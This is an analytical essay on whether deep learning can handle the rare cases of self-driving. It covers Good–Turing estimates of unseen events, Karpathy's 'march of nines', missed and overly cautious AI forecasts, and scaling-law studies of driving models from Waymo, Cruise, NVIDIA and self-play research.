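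Simple physics supports Cummings, however. A turn with a radius of 10 metres at 40 mph requires a sideways force of more than three times the car's weight, and ordinary tyres can provide a force about equal to that weight. The Prius would have had to brake sharply before turning. The software seems to have given too much weight to the car's lane, which made a turn likely, even though its speed made one unlikely.

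Cummings argues that a system can put a probability on each outcome and still be unable to determine whether its estimates are good enough to act on. She thinks this is equally true of chatbots. Kalai and colleagues, for example, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

But Kalai and colleagues' explanation is less damning for deep learning. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right therefore has a better expected score than "I don't know". If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's internal numbers can help predict whether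 its answer is correct. So Cummings's claim that these models cannot assess their own estimates looks too strong. Some of the overconfidence comes from how developers score the models, which developers can change.

The problem is harder for a car than for a chatbot, because a car has no equivalent of "I don't know" that is always safe. Stopping halfway through a left turn, for example, can be as risky as continuing.

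### How often something new turns up

The second premise is partly a question of statistics. Suppose a fleet has logged 1,000 unusual events, with these invented counts:

| How often a kind of event appears in the log | Number of kinds | Number of events |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 60 | 60 |
| Twice | 20 | 40 |
| Three times or more | 50 | 900 |

What is the chance that the next unusual event will be of a kind not in the log? Simply using the observed frequencies gives zero, because, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out, they share out all the probability among kinds that have already appeared. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, does better:

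chance that the next case is new ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of cases seen

Here that is 60 ÷ 1,000, or 6%. This works because an event removed from the log at random has a 6% chance of being the only one of its kind, and so of being new to anyone who had only the other 999. The next event has nearly the same chance of being new to the full log.

A similar formula gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind seen only once before. Twice the number of kinds seen twice, divided by the number of cases, is 4%. So about one unusual event in ten would have at most one earlier example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) develops this idea into a measure of how often a deployed system will face situations for which it has too few examples to be reliable.

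*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) also linked the estimate to false statements by language models, and Kalai and colleagues extended the result. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only on that text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds for facts that follow no pattern. Traffic has many patterns, so a car may still handle a new kind of event correctly.

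Koopman (2018) used two imaginary worlds to show why the length of the tail matters. In both, a test fleet drives a billion miles and meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The last row adds the Good–Turing estimate to his figures.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of the same kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
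| Kinds seen during the test | practically all | about 1% |
| Distance between surprises after engineers fix every kind seen | very long, with luck | 1.01 million miles |
| Chance that the next surprise is new | under 0.01% | about 99% |

The two fleets have the same safety record at the end of the test, but one company has nearly finished and the other has barely started. Their logs differ, because in the long-tailed world almost every surprise appears only once. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that no estimator works for every distribution, but Good–Turing works for many long-tailed ones, the kind that worries Koopman.

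The number of kinds of rare case depends on how broadly a "kind" is defined. If a fix for overturned trailers also works for overturned tankers and fallen cranes, 100,000 kinds may shrink to a few hundred. Koopman's table assumes that each fix works for only one kind. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he agreed that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations would help, but warned that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing could still fall short if the tail is heavy enough. The premise that the world keeps producing distant cases therefore partly depends on the premise that networks generalise badly, because fewer cases are distant from a network's examples when it generalises well.

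Developers can also simulate rare cases. Gizmodo's *Waymo Catches World Model Fever* (2026) describes simulations of tornadoes, floods and an elephant on the road. Critics reply that cars will still encounter situations that were not simulated. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, Marcus cites a driverless car that got stuck in wet concrete in San Francisco, days after the state allowed robotaxi companies to expand there.

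### Once in a lifetime, many times over

A large fleet will encounter events that most drivers never see. Hawkins (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had driven over 170 million miles, or 200 human lifetimes of driving at 850,000 miles each. Over that distance, the fleet would have encountered a typical once-in-a-lifetime event about 200 times, and an event that only one driver in a hundred ever encounters about twice. A robotaxi company therefore needs a plan for events so rare that an individual driver can reasonably go without one.

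The same exposure gives the company more to learn from. Waymo (2023) says that its software learns from events across the whole fleet, so all the cars can benefit from one car's strange encounter. Whether this learning keeps pace with new problems depends on how many different rare events there are. If there are 100,000 possible surprises, as in Koopman's scenario, a larger fleet mostly finds new problems.

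Rarity does not explain every failure, though. Tech Brew (2026) notes that Waymo's cars have had trouble with school buses, which are too common to count as edge cases. These failures are embarrassing for the companies, but they are poor evidence that deep learning fails on rare cases, because more examples should help most with common situations like this.

### Whether people do better

People also fail on rare cases, so they would not have general intelligence if it meant never failing in an unfamiliar situation. They fail on common cases too, because they speed, drink or don't pay attention. The driver of the Prius was speeding in the wrong lane. Waymo counts 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 340 for its human benchmark.

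Critics can reasonably reply that ordinary driving makes up most of the miles, so a car that never gets tired or distracted can have a better overall record than people while doing worse in strange situations. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman treats a net reduction in harm as only a starting point.

People also seem to adapt better than some trained systems do. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) discusses AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that could beat top human players at the video game StarCraft II. At first it could play only on maps it knew, whereas even weak human players can cope with a new map. AlphaStar dates from 2019 and is a poor guide to current systems, but it shows that a system can be highly skilled and still very inflexible.

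The comparison with people therefore weakens the third premise but doesn't refute it. General intelligence can't require perfection on rare cases, but it may well require handling them about as well as a sensible person who has never seen them before.

### Whether a cautious stop is enough

A driverless car may not need to understand a strange situation if it can notice that something is wrong and stop. People do this too. Marcus's own example of common sense is a driver who comes across a parade, sees a lot of people and decides to wait.

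Deciding when and where to stop is difficult. Cummings notes that a stopped robotaxi can block a junction or keep out a fire engine, sometimes for hours. She describes a driver trapped among 20 Cruise cars that had all lost contact with their operations centre. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, describes how hundreds of Waymo robotaxis stalled during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, snarling traffic across the city. Hundreds of cars stopping for the same reason can create an emergency.

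Companies handle many of these stops through remote assistance. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls it the "unlikely hero" of such cases, though he wants the industry to take its effectiveness more seriously. It can work well for a taxi service if enough staff are available when many cars need help at once. It is a weaker answer to Marcus's argument, because the car hands the unfamiliar part of the problem to a person.

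## The argument from unfinished self-driving to distant general intelligence

A taxi company can operate with cars that sometimes need help from a person, but some critics see that need for help as a sign that AGI is far away. Driving is a limited job that most adults find routine. Companies have spent well over a decade and billions of dollars trying to automate it, with huge amounts of recorded driving to train on. The critics argue that if deep learning still hasn't fully automated driving, it can't be close to doing everything else people do.

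There are two arguments here, and either could be right without the other. The technical argument is that driving is a minimum test of general intelligence, and no machine can yet drive everywhere a person can. The historical argument is that well-informed people gave confident dates for driverless cars and missed them, which is a reason to doubt confident dates for AGI.

### Driving as a minimum test

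The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the technical argument in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019). He started with a remark by Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo. Urmson had once hoped that his son would never need a driving licence, but he now expected driverless cars to join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks reasoned that a human-level AGI could certainly drive, but a self-driving car needn't have general intelligence, so AGI must take at least as long to achieve as self-driving.

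Brooks's logic is fine, but the figure of 30 to 50 years is doubtful. A reader of the essay quoted other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50. Brooks replied that Urmson meant Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away. In the quotations, though, that period seems to be how long the cars would take to spread. An AGI would have to be able to drive, but it could exist before self-driving cars had replaced the world's cars. Brooks's argument depends on when a machine can first drive anywhere a person can, and Urmson's remark doesn't give that date.

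Brooks also concluded more than his premises allow. Eighteen researchers interviewed for a book by Martin Ford had given an average date of 2099 for AGI, and Brooks called them "wildly optimistic". But Urmson's range ends in 2069, thirty years earlier. Brooks's conclusion therefore depends on his further belief that driving is "a very low bound", with a great deal left to do after it. Slow progress on cars isn't evidence for that belief, though it may be true.

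The argument also works in reverse. If an AGI could drive, anyone who expects AGI by 2030 should also expect a machine that can drive by 2030. Urmson's estimate presumably assumed that AGI would not arrive first. Brooks has shown that "AGI soon" and "driving in 50 years" can't both be right, but we need other evidence to decide which one to give up.

Defining AGI without motor skills, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, does little to weaken the argument. Machines can already work the pedals, and the unfinished part of driving is mostly perception and judgement, which any broad definition of AGI includes.

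By late 2025 some sceptics had also made a stronger claim, that science, journalism and management are harder than driving, so a method that struggles with driving should struggle with them even more. They also pointed to the state of the industry. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2021, and General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo made deals in 2018 for up to 82,000 vehicles, but had a fleet of about 2,000 in August 2025.

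This second claim ranks jobs by difficulty, which Brooks never needed to do, and that makes it easier to refute. If machines master one of the "harder" jobs before driving, the ranking is wrong, but it would still be true that an AGI has to be able to drive.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in about 2014 an early Waymo car had driven him around Palo Alto perfectly, and that he had thought the product was very close. In the same interview he described self-driving as "not even near done".

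Karpathy explains the delay as a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. A project with a 90% demonstration has therefore done about a fifth of the work needed to reach 99.999%. Karpathy guessed that his five years at Tesla covered two or three nines. At that pace, the remaining four would take roughly seven to ten years.

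Reliability matters even more when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and any error ruins the result, the chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. For a task with 100 steps:

| Reliability of each step | Equal efforts needed | Chance of finishing all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 2 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 99% |
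| 99.999% | 5 | 99.9% |

Karpathy offered equal effort per nine as a rule of thumb and didn't measure it. The rule would hold in Koopman's imaginary world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, each turning up about once every 100 billion miles, if engineers fixed each kind as soon as it appeared. After m billion miles, the share of kinds yet to appear would be e^(−m/100), which falls to a tenth of its previous value every 230 billion miles, so each nine would take the same mileage. In his world with only 100 kinds, each nine would take 230 million miles.

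Some real surprises are more common than others, and engineers meet the frequent ones first, so each extra nine of reliability should take more miles than the last. But a larger fleet covers those miles faster, and a model that generalises better can handle many kinds of surprise at once. Equal effort per nine is a reasonable middle guess, but the effort could easily rise or fall with each one.

The number of nines driving needs also depends on the unit. Patel puts human drivers at one mistake every 400,000 miles, or about every seven years. That is between five and six nines per mile, but between seven and eight per second at 30 mph. The ratio of a car's error rate to the target rate is the useful quantity because it is the same in any unit. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, calls the rate of human intervention the key measure for driverless cars. Karpathy suspects that remote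 staff do more than most people expect, though he admits he has no inside knowledge of Waymo.

The same arithmetic also supports a more optimistic view. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that becomes about 690 steps. If each additional nine takes equal effort, steady work repeatedly multiplies the length of the longest feasible task by ten. The same rate of progress could therefore look very slow in a car but very fast in an AI agent judged by the length of the tasks it can finish.

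Karpathy himself uses the march of nines to argue about how long AGI will take, and he thinks it is at least a decade away (Fortune, 2025). He told Patel that he was optimistic and thought the problem was tractable. He said he sounded gloomy only because he was reacting to forecasts that made no sense to him.

### Retries and checking

The most common reply is that a single driving error can cause a crash that can't be undone, while many other tasks allow another attempt. Suppose a model completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and a program can tell whether the result is right. Five independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, and ten give 99%. Checking each step also helps. If a checker catches nine errors in ten and the model redoes those steps, reliability per step rises from 99% to about 99.9% without any improvement in the model.

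Karpathy accepts this for casual programming, where an error does little harm. He thinks serious software is more like driving, because one mistake can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. Patel added that an error rate that sounds excellent for a person may not be good enough for an AI. If a programming agent made one disastrous mistake in every seven years of work, a thousand copies working at ten times human speed would make the first one in about six hours.

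Retries also need a good checker and varied errors. If the checker in the first example accepts one in ten wrong results, about 15% of the results it accepts will be wrong, however many attempts the model makes. A model with a blind spot may also fail in the same way every time. Marcus's networks trained on even numbers, for example, would have gotten the last digit wrong on every attempt.

There is now some evidence on how well checking works in practice. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI programming tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but software output did not rise by as much. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review: reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Firms can catch mistakes in code before they matter,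 which usually isn't possible with a car on the road, but the checking takes a lot of time when people have to do it.

So this reply is strong for tasks whose results can be checked easily and reliably, such as a proof that a computer can verify line by line. It is much weaker for a legal strategy or a management decision, where a mistake might take years to discover.

### Small computers and little time

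A car also has much less computing power and time for each decision than a model in a data centre. When Patel raised this difference, Karpathy called it "roughly right", but added that AI doing office work on a huge scale would also be limited in speed, because someone has to supply the computing power.

Sceptics have a good answer to the claim that limited onboard computing explains the delay. A company could fill the boot of a test car with expensive processors. If the onboard computer were the main obstacle, that car would drive impressively well, and the company would have good reason to show it off. This argument isn't decisive, since a company may not want to train a large model that it can't put in the cars it sells, and more processors don't guarantee that a long chain of reasoning will finish in a tenth of a second. Still, the limits on computing explain only part of the delay unless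 someone can show that a car does much better without them.

Patel suggested another difference. He said much of the past decade went into teaching cars to perceive the world reliably and have a little common sense, and general models now come with a good deal of both. Taking AI into a new occupation might therefore be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't convinced. He agreed that general models generalise better than single-purpose systems, but said they were still quite unreliable and had many gaps to fill.

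He conceded more on cost. Each additional robotaxi requires a whole car, whereas another copy of a chatbot requires only computing power. "Bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world," he said. He also thinks Waymo has so few cars largely because they aren't yet economical. If so, the size of its fleet is poor evidence about deep learning, because a car could drive perfectly and still lose money.

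### Which jobs are hard for a machine

The claim that AI should be able to drive before it can do science assumes that the same things are difficult for machines as for people. Roboticists have long doubted this. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that abstract reasoning is often easier for computers than the perception and movement that a small child manages without effort. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel easy to us even though they are complicated.

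Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

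Most people who can drive can't do research mathematics, so this is a clear counterexample to the idea that machines will master easy human jobs first. It doesn't show how soon they will master the rest of science. Mathematical work is unusually easy to check, and a failed proof hurts nobody, so mathematics is close to the best case for trying again after a failure.

Brooks's argument still holds, because a system that can prove theorems but can't cope with a snowstorm isn't generally intelligent in his sense. But it now matters less in practice, because it limits how soon machines could do everything and is little help in predicting how much they will do before then. AI could transform research and office work long before it could replace every driver.

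### The missed dates

The record on driverless cars is as bad as critics say. According to Brooks's 2019 essay, Elon Musk predicted in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017. In 2017 he said that people would be able to sleep in their Teslas in about two years. In 2019 he promised that a million cars needing no attention from anyone inside would be on the road the following year. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, normally an AI enthusiast, doubted this and joked that he would eat the million robotaxis if they appeared. Brooks predicted that no Tesla taxis would be driving the public around without a safety driver at the end of 2020, and he was right.

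Other car executives made predictions similar to Musk's. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes that Brooks collected their predictions from 2017 onwards that self-driving cars would be generally available within a few years, and that none had come true by 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) describes how Brooks scores his own dated predictions alongside other people's. One of his was that 50 major US cities would not have driverless taxi services before 2028. He later made this test easier for the companies by counting services in which a remote operator can intervene, but still scored the prediction early.

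Forecasts about deep learning have also been wrong outside driving. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern deep learning, predicted that it would outperform radiologists within about five years. Demand for radiologists has since gone up. Software did get much better at reading scans, but radiologists do more than that, so even an accurate forecast about the software would have been a poor guide to demand for radiologists.

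Forecasts about language models make a more direct test of the historical argument. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in a year. He later said that the 90% figure had come true within Anthropic and some companies it works with. For the industry as a whole, it was far too early:

- A JetBrains survey of developers put the AI-generated share of new code at 47%, as Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, reported in October 2026.
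- Google's figure was 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cautions that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured.
- At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the new production code by June 2026, according to Ghosh (2026), in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*.

The sceptics who compared Amodei's prediction to the missed robotaxi dates were right about the timing. Around the start of 2026, one of them gave AI "essentially no chance" of writing 90% of commercial production code that year, and with a few weeks left that looks correct for the industry. But the same sceptic misjudged the trend, seeing no good evidence that such a change was even beginning while AI's share of Google's code was partway through its rise from a half to three-quarters.

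### Forecasts that were too slow

If missed dates are a reason for doubt, forecasts that proved too cautious should also count. Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that nearly everyone had underestimated its progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

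| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Musk, 2015: Teslas will have "complete autonomy" by 2017 | Still Level 2 in customers' cars in late 2025 |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within six months | About half in a 2026 survey |
| Todd, 2025: AI will score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025: AI will score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
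| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic will reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd himself had put the chance that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had thought the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries might be bigger. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

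"Almost everyone" is probably too strong. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, compared the median forecasts from a survey about 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Most of the other forecasts were also close, but on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median was 62% and the result was 82%. The larger errors came in 2026. In March, Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the software forecasts she had made on 14 January already felt "much too conservative". She works at METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete. A steady march of nines would show up as rapid growth in that measure.

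Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen. That rule would have failed badly for Musk, whose predicted two years turned into more than ten. It also fails for Amodei's prediction if he meant all code, because the share was still about half when the eighteen months were up.

The forecasts that were too early mostly concerned widespread use, in cars that anyone could buy or across a whole industry's code. Those that were too late mostly concerned what the best models could do on a test or an open problem. Revenue is an exception, since people adopted chatbots faster than superforecasters expected. But the majority, with whom Todd agrees, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The history of driverless cars is therefore a good reason to doubt a confident date for AI taking over most jobs, but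 a much weaker reason to doubt that a model will soon do something new.

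## The case that larger models and more data will close the gap

Many AI researchers think deep learning models fail in rare cases mostly because they are too small and were trained on too little data. These researchers expect failures to become less common as computing power gets cheaper and companies collect more data.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known statement of this view in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps for a while, but that more general methods then overtake those programs by using more computing power. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the stopping-distance example, Sutton would presumably bet on more data and a more flexible model rather than on hand-coding the physics of braking.

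In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan measured how language models improve with computing power. They found that the loss, a measure of prediction error, followed a power law, falling by roughly a tenth for every tenfold increase in computing power. Baniodeh and colleagues note that the pattern held over seven orders of magnitude. A company could therefore train some small models and use their results to estimate how well a much more expensive one would do.

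Waymo now makes a similar claim about cars. Its *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* says developers can "begin to know with certainty" that larger and better data and models will improve performance. The study behind this claim used far more driving data than earlier ones, but its results don't make that improvement certain.

### Waymo's 84 models

The study starts from a formula that researchers also use for language models:

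L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training examples. Researchers estimate the other values by experiment. A/N^α is the error from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the error from having too little data. E is the error that remains however large N and D become, because two drivers in the same position may do different things.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that E is 1.0, the other two terms are 0.4 each, and α and β are both 0.5. The loss is then 1.8. Making the model four times larger halves the model-size term and lowers the loss to 1.6. Even an infinitely large model would only lower it to 1.4, because the data term would still be 0.4. Quadrupling both the parameters and the data also gives 1.4, so it is better to increase both.

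Computing power limits how far a company can do that, because the computation needed for training grows roughly with N times D. To find the best balance, Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, at seven levels of computation. At each level, larger models trained on fewer examples, and the loss was lowest at an intermediate size.

Their data table lists 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving. The team cut this into 59.8 million half-minute segments, and then into 541 million overlapping examples. With C for the amount of computation, the best balance followed these rules:

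- best number of parameters ∝ C^0.63
- best number of examples ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computation, the model should therefore be about 4.3 times larger (10^0.63) and trained on about 2.8 times as much data (10^0.44). With a thousand times the computation, it should be 78 times larger and trained on 21 times the data. The two multipliers for a tenfold increase should have a product of about ten, but their product is nearly twelve. The difference is within the margins of error on the exponents, which are 0.08 and 0.06.

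Twenty-one times the data would be over 9 million hours. A robotaxi fleet could record that much, but the study used only human driving, and robotaxis have no human driver. They can still record the human drivers around them. When the researchers trained models only on other road users' movements, ten miles of observation was worth two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. All the recordings came from Waymo's cars, so footage from elsewhere may be less useful.

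The researchers offer two explanations for why the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same amount of computation. Driving may require less stored knowledge and more spatial reasoning. A model may also need a lot of data to learn the less common kinds of driving, because most recordings show cars going straight. The second explanation, if correct, partly supports the critics, because it means the method needs so much data due to uncommon situations.

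### From lower loss to better driving

A model can predict recorded driving well and still drive badly. Researchers therefore also use closed-loop tests, in which the model's own actions change what happens next. In Waymo's version, the model drove a simulated car for 30 seconds among other road users, some replaying recorded movements and others reacting to the car. It failed if it caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The team first adjusted every model to be about equally assertive, so that a model couldn't score well just by being timid.

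Failures fell as training computation grew, in much the same pattern as the loss. This was an advance because earlier studies had often found that better predictions did not lead to better driving. The researchers think their result differs because they kept the design simple and changed only the scale.

The driving experiments varied computation by a factor of a few hundred at most, compared with ten million for language models. The researchers say this range is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance. Their failure count also reflects both crashes and how closely the model matched a human's progress, so a fall in failures might not mean an equal fall in crashes.

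The loss curve may also be flattening. A power law with a constant added fitted the results better than a pure power law, which could mean that the models were getting close to E, the part of the loss that cannot be removed. The researchers think the more likely causes are too little data, too much overlap between examples, and scene descriptions that left out useful details. If they are right, the loss can be reduced further, but if the constant is mostly E, more computation will not help much with this task.

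These measures are averages, which is their biggest weakness in the dispute over rare cases. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is rare and has a loss of 5, while the others have a loss of 0.5. The average is 0.50045. If further training cuts the loss on ordinary scenes by 1% but doubles it on the rare ones, the average still falls, to 0.49595. Waymo chose its simulated scenarios to be interesting and diverse, which helps, but the study gives one total for all of them, so we can't tell whether the strangest situations improved as quickly as the rest.

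### How much data better driving takes

Huang and colleagues trained versions of DriveGPT, Cruise's model, with 1.5 million to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 120 million segments of human driving. They estimated that cutting their best loss by 10% would take another 350 million examples, and cutting it by 20% would take another 1.4 billion. They found that larger models stopped lowering the loss beyond about 100 million parameters, and concluded that data was the bottleneck. The version that drove a real car had only 8 million parameters.

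The loss figures understate how much scale helped, because a small change in loss can go with a large change in driving. The paper's fitted curve implies that going from 2.2 million examples to 120 million lowers the loss by about a third. Over the same range, the share of planned paths that ran into another road user fell by 80%, and so did the share that left the road.

The gains slowed as the data grew. Collisions fell by 73% when the data grew about tenfold, from 2.2 million examples to 21 million, but by only another 27% when it grew nearly sixfold again. Each additional nine in the march of nines requires ten times fewer errors. That would take almost 300 times as much data at the average rate over the whole range, and about 300,000 times as much at the slower rate after 21 million examples. A few data points can't support a real forecast, and this comparison kept the model at 26 million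 parameters, but it does suggest that recording more human driving won't be enough by itself.

An NVIDIA study, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), is more discouraging. The researchers trained a fairly simple model to go straight from camera images to a path, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Its predictions kept improving with more data, but a further 5% improvement would have needed about 273,000 more hours. In a simulator, on two highway routes with little traffic, the distance the model drove before leaving the road stopped improving at about one kilometre, once the training data reached 256 hours.

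The likely cause, which Pomerleau warned about in ALVINN, is that recordings of good driving rarely show a car recovering from a small error. Adding more of these recordings doesn't change that.

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also found a power law when comparing predictions with recorded driving, but not in closed-loop tests. Waymo's study had much more data than NVIDIA's, gave its models a list of objects instead of camera images, and chose each move from 128 possible paths. Any of these differences could explain why Waymo's models kept getting better at driving. These results suggest that scale can improve closed-loop driving, but not for every design.

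Naumann and colleagues also found that a larger network can reach the same accuracy with less data. A network with 31.5 million parameters needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match one with 18.4 million parameters trained on 8,192 hours, a reduction of 63%. For lane changes, the reduction was 78%. A company that is short of data can therefore get some of the benefit of more data by using a larger model, at least until the model becomes too large for the data, as happened with DriveGPT.

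### Getting more out of each recording

Defenders of scaling can propose using a larger computer to make the model learn more from each recording, without claiming that copying human drivers is the best use of it. Li and colleagues did this by adding image prediction to their driving models. Researchers use the term "world model" for a model that predicts how its surroundings will change.

They tested the idea with 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million frames of driving. One model that learned only from the car's path improved by 4% when its data grew from 700,000 frames to 70 million, and its average error was still about 1.5 metres. With image prediction added, the error fell by 34% over the same range, to 1.06 metres, and the collision rate was 20% lower than without it.

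Image prediction helped a second design less. That model kept improving without it, and adding it reduced the final error by only 4%, though collisions fell by 16%. The test had only 100 scenarios. So image prediction seems to help, but how much depends on the design.

### Learning from simulated traffic

Self-play trains a driving model without having it imitate human drivers. Copies of the model control many cars in a simulator, and each learns from its encounters with the others. Because the cars make mistakes, the training includes near-misses and recoveries that are rare in recordings of good drivers.

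*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train a model in three stages to drive from camera images.

1. A small "teacher" network learns by trial and error, with penalties for things like collisions and leaving the road. It receives the exact positions of nearby objects, which makes training cheap enough to run for 25 billion steps.
2. A larger "student" learns from simple computer-drawn images. The student controls the cars, while the teacher shows what it would have done in each situation the student gets into. This stage took 150 million steps.
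3. The researchers retrain the part of the student that interprets images, so that it can use real camera pictures. The part that plans the path stays the same.

The second stage addresses the problem in NVIDIA's study by training the student to recover when it drifts towards the edge of the road. A similar model that only copied recorded driving stopped improving after about 100 million steps, while the self-play model kept improving.

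On a closed-loop test built from real street scenes, a simple version of the self-play model scored 33.2, compared with 20.7 for the same design trained on human driving. A more advanced version scored 38.5, compared with 35.7. But in the most extreme scenarios, the advanced self-play model did much worse than the one trained on human driving, scoring 21.6 to its 32.5. The researchers found that the model trained on human driving drove fast and sometimes outran cars that were trying to hit it, while the self-play model gave way and got stuck. Across the whole test, the self-play model's collisions averaged about 2 metres per second, compared with 5 for the model trained on human driving.

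Self-play gives the scaling view a good answer to the shortage of driving data, since more computing power produces more experience, but a weaker one to Marcus. The simulator draws vehicles and people as boxes, and Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting. It can produce endless rare combinations of ordinary traffic, like the bus that braked while its front section was hidden, but not wet concrete unless someone adds it.

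### Faster progress in language models

Language models have also started to improve faster, though larger models and more data may not be the main reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of four measures, starting around the time that developers introduced reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In the same few months, models also used more computing power for each answer, and developers trained them more heavily with reinforcement learning. These changes fit Sutton's broad argument for general methods that use a lot of computing power, which is different from the claim that the same methods will keep working if companies only scale them up.

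The one measure that didn't show faster progress was based on WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. If so, the faster progress on other measures came partly from practice on particular kinds of task, and critics can fairly ask how far it carries over to others.

### Tesla's data and its small computer

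Sceptics of the scaling view cite Tesla as a counterexample. For years it has collected data from a huge number of customers' cars and trained its networks on more and more of it. The sceptics argue that if scale were enough, Tesla should have solved self-driving by now, as some of them once expected it to.

Tesla's defenders answer that the company has scaled up its data but not its model. The computer in its recent cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, which limits the size of the model however much data the company has. In the loss formula, Tesla has made the data term, B/D^β, very small but can't further reduce the model-size term, A/N^α. The defenders therefore expect an unusually large gain when a bigger computer removes the limit.

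The logic is sound, but it's hard to tell how much of Tesla's trouble it explains. At two bytes per parameter, 16 gigabytes could hold a model with at most 8 billion parameters. That is dozens of times more than the best models in the Waymo and Cruise studies had, although those models didn't have to interpret camera images. Speed may be the tighter limit. One model that Li and colleagues built on a network with about 8 billion parameters took 118 milliseconds per decision on a powerful data-centre chip. Adding a smaller network only reduced that to 74 milliseconds.

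The two sides also disagree about how far Tesla has to go. Around the start of 2026, one sceptic estimated that its system needed to be more than 10,000 times more reliable. He believed that drivers had to intervene more than once every 100 miles, and he took the target to be one intervention per million miles. A defender, who like the sceptic lacked good data, guessed that the system needed to be only 5 to 20 times more reliable to match people.

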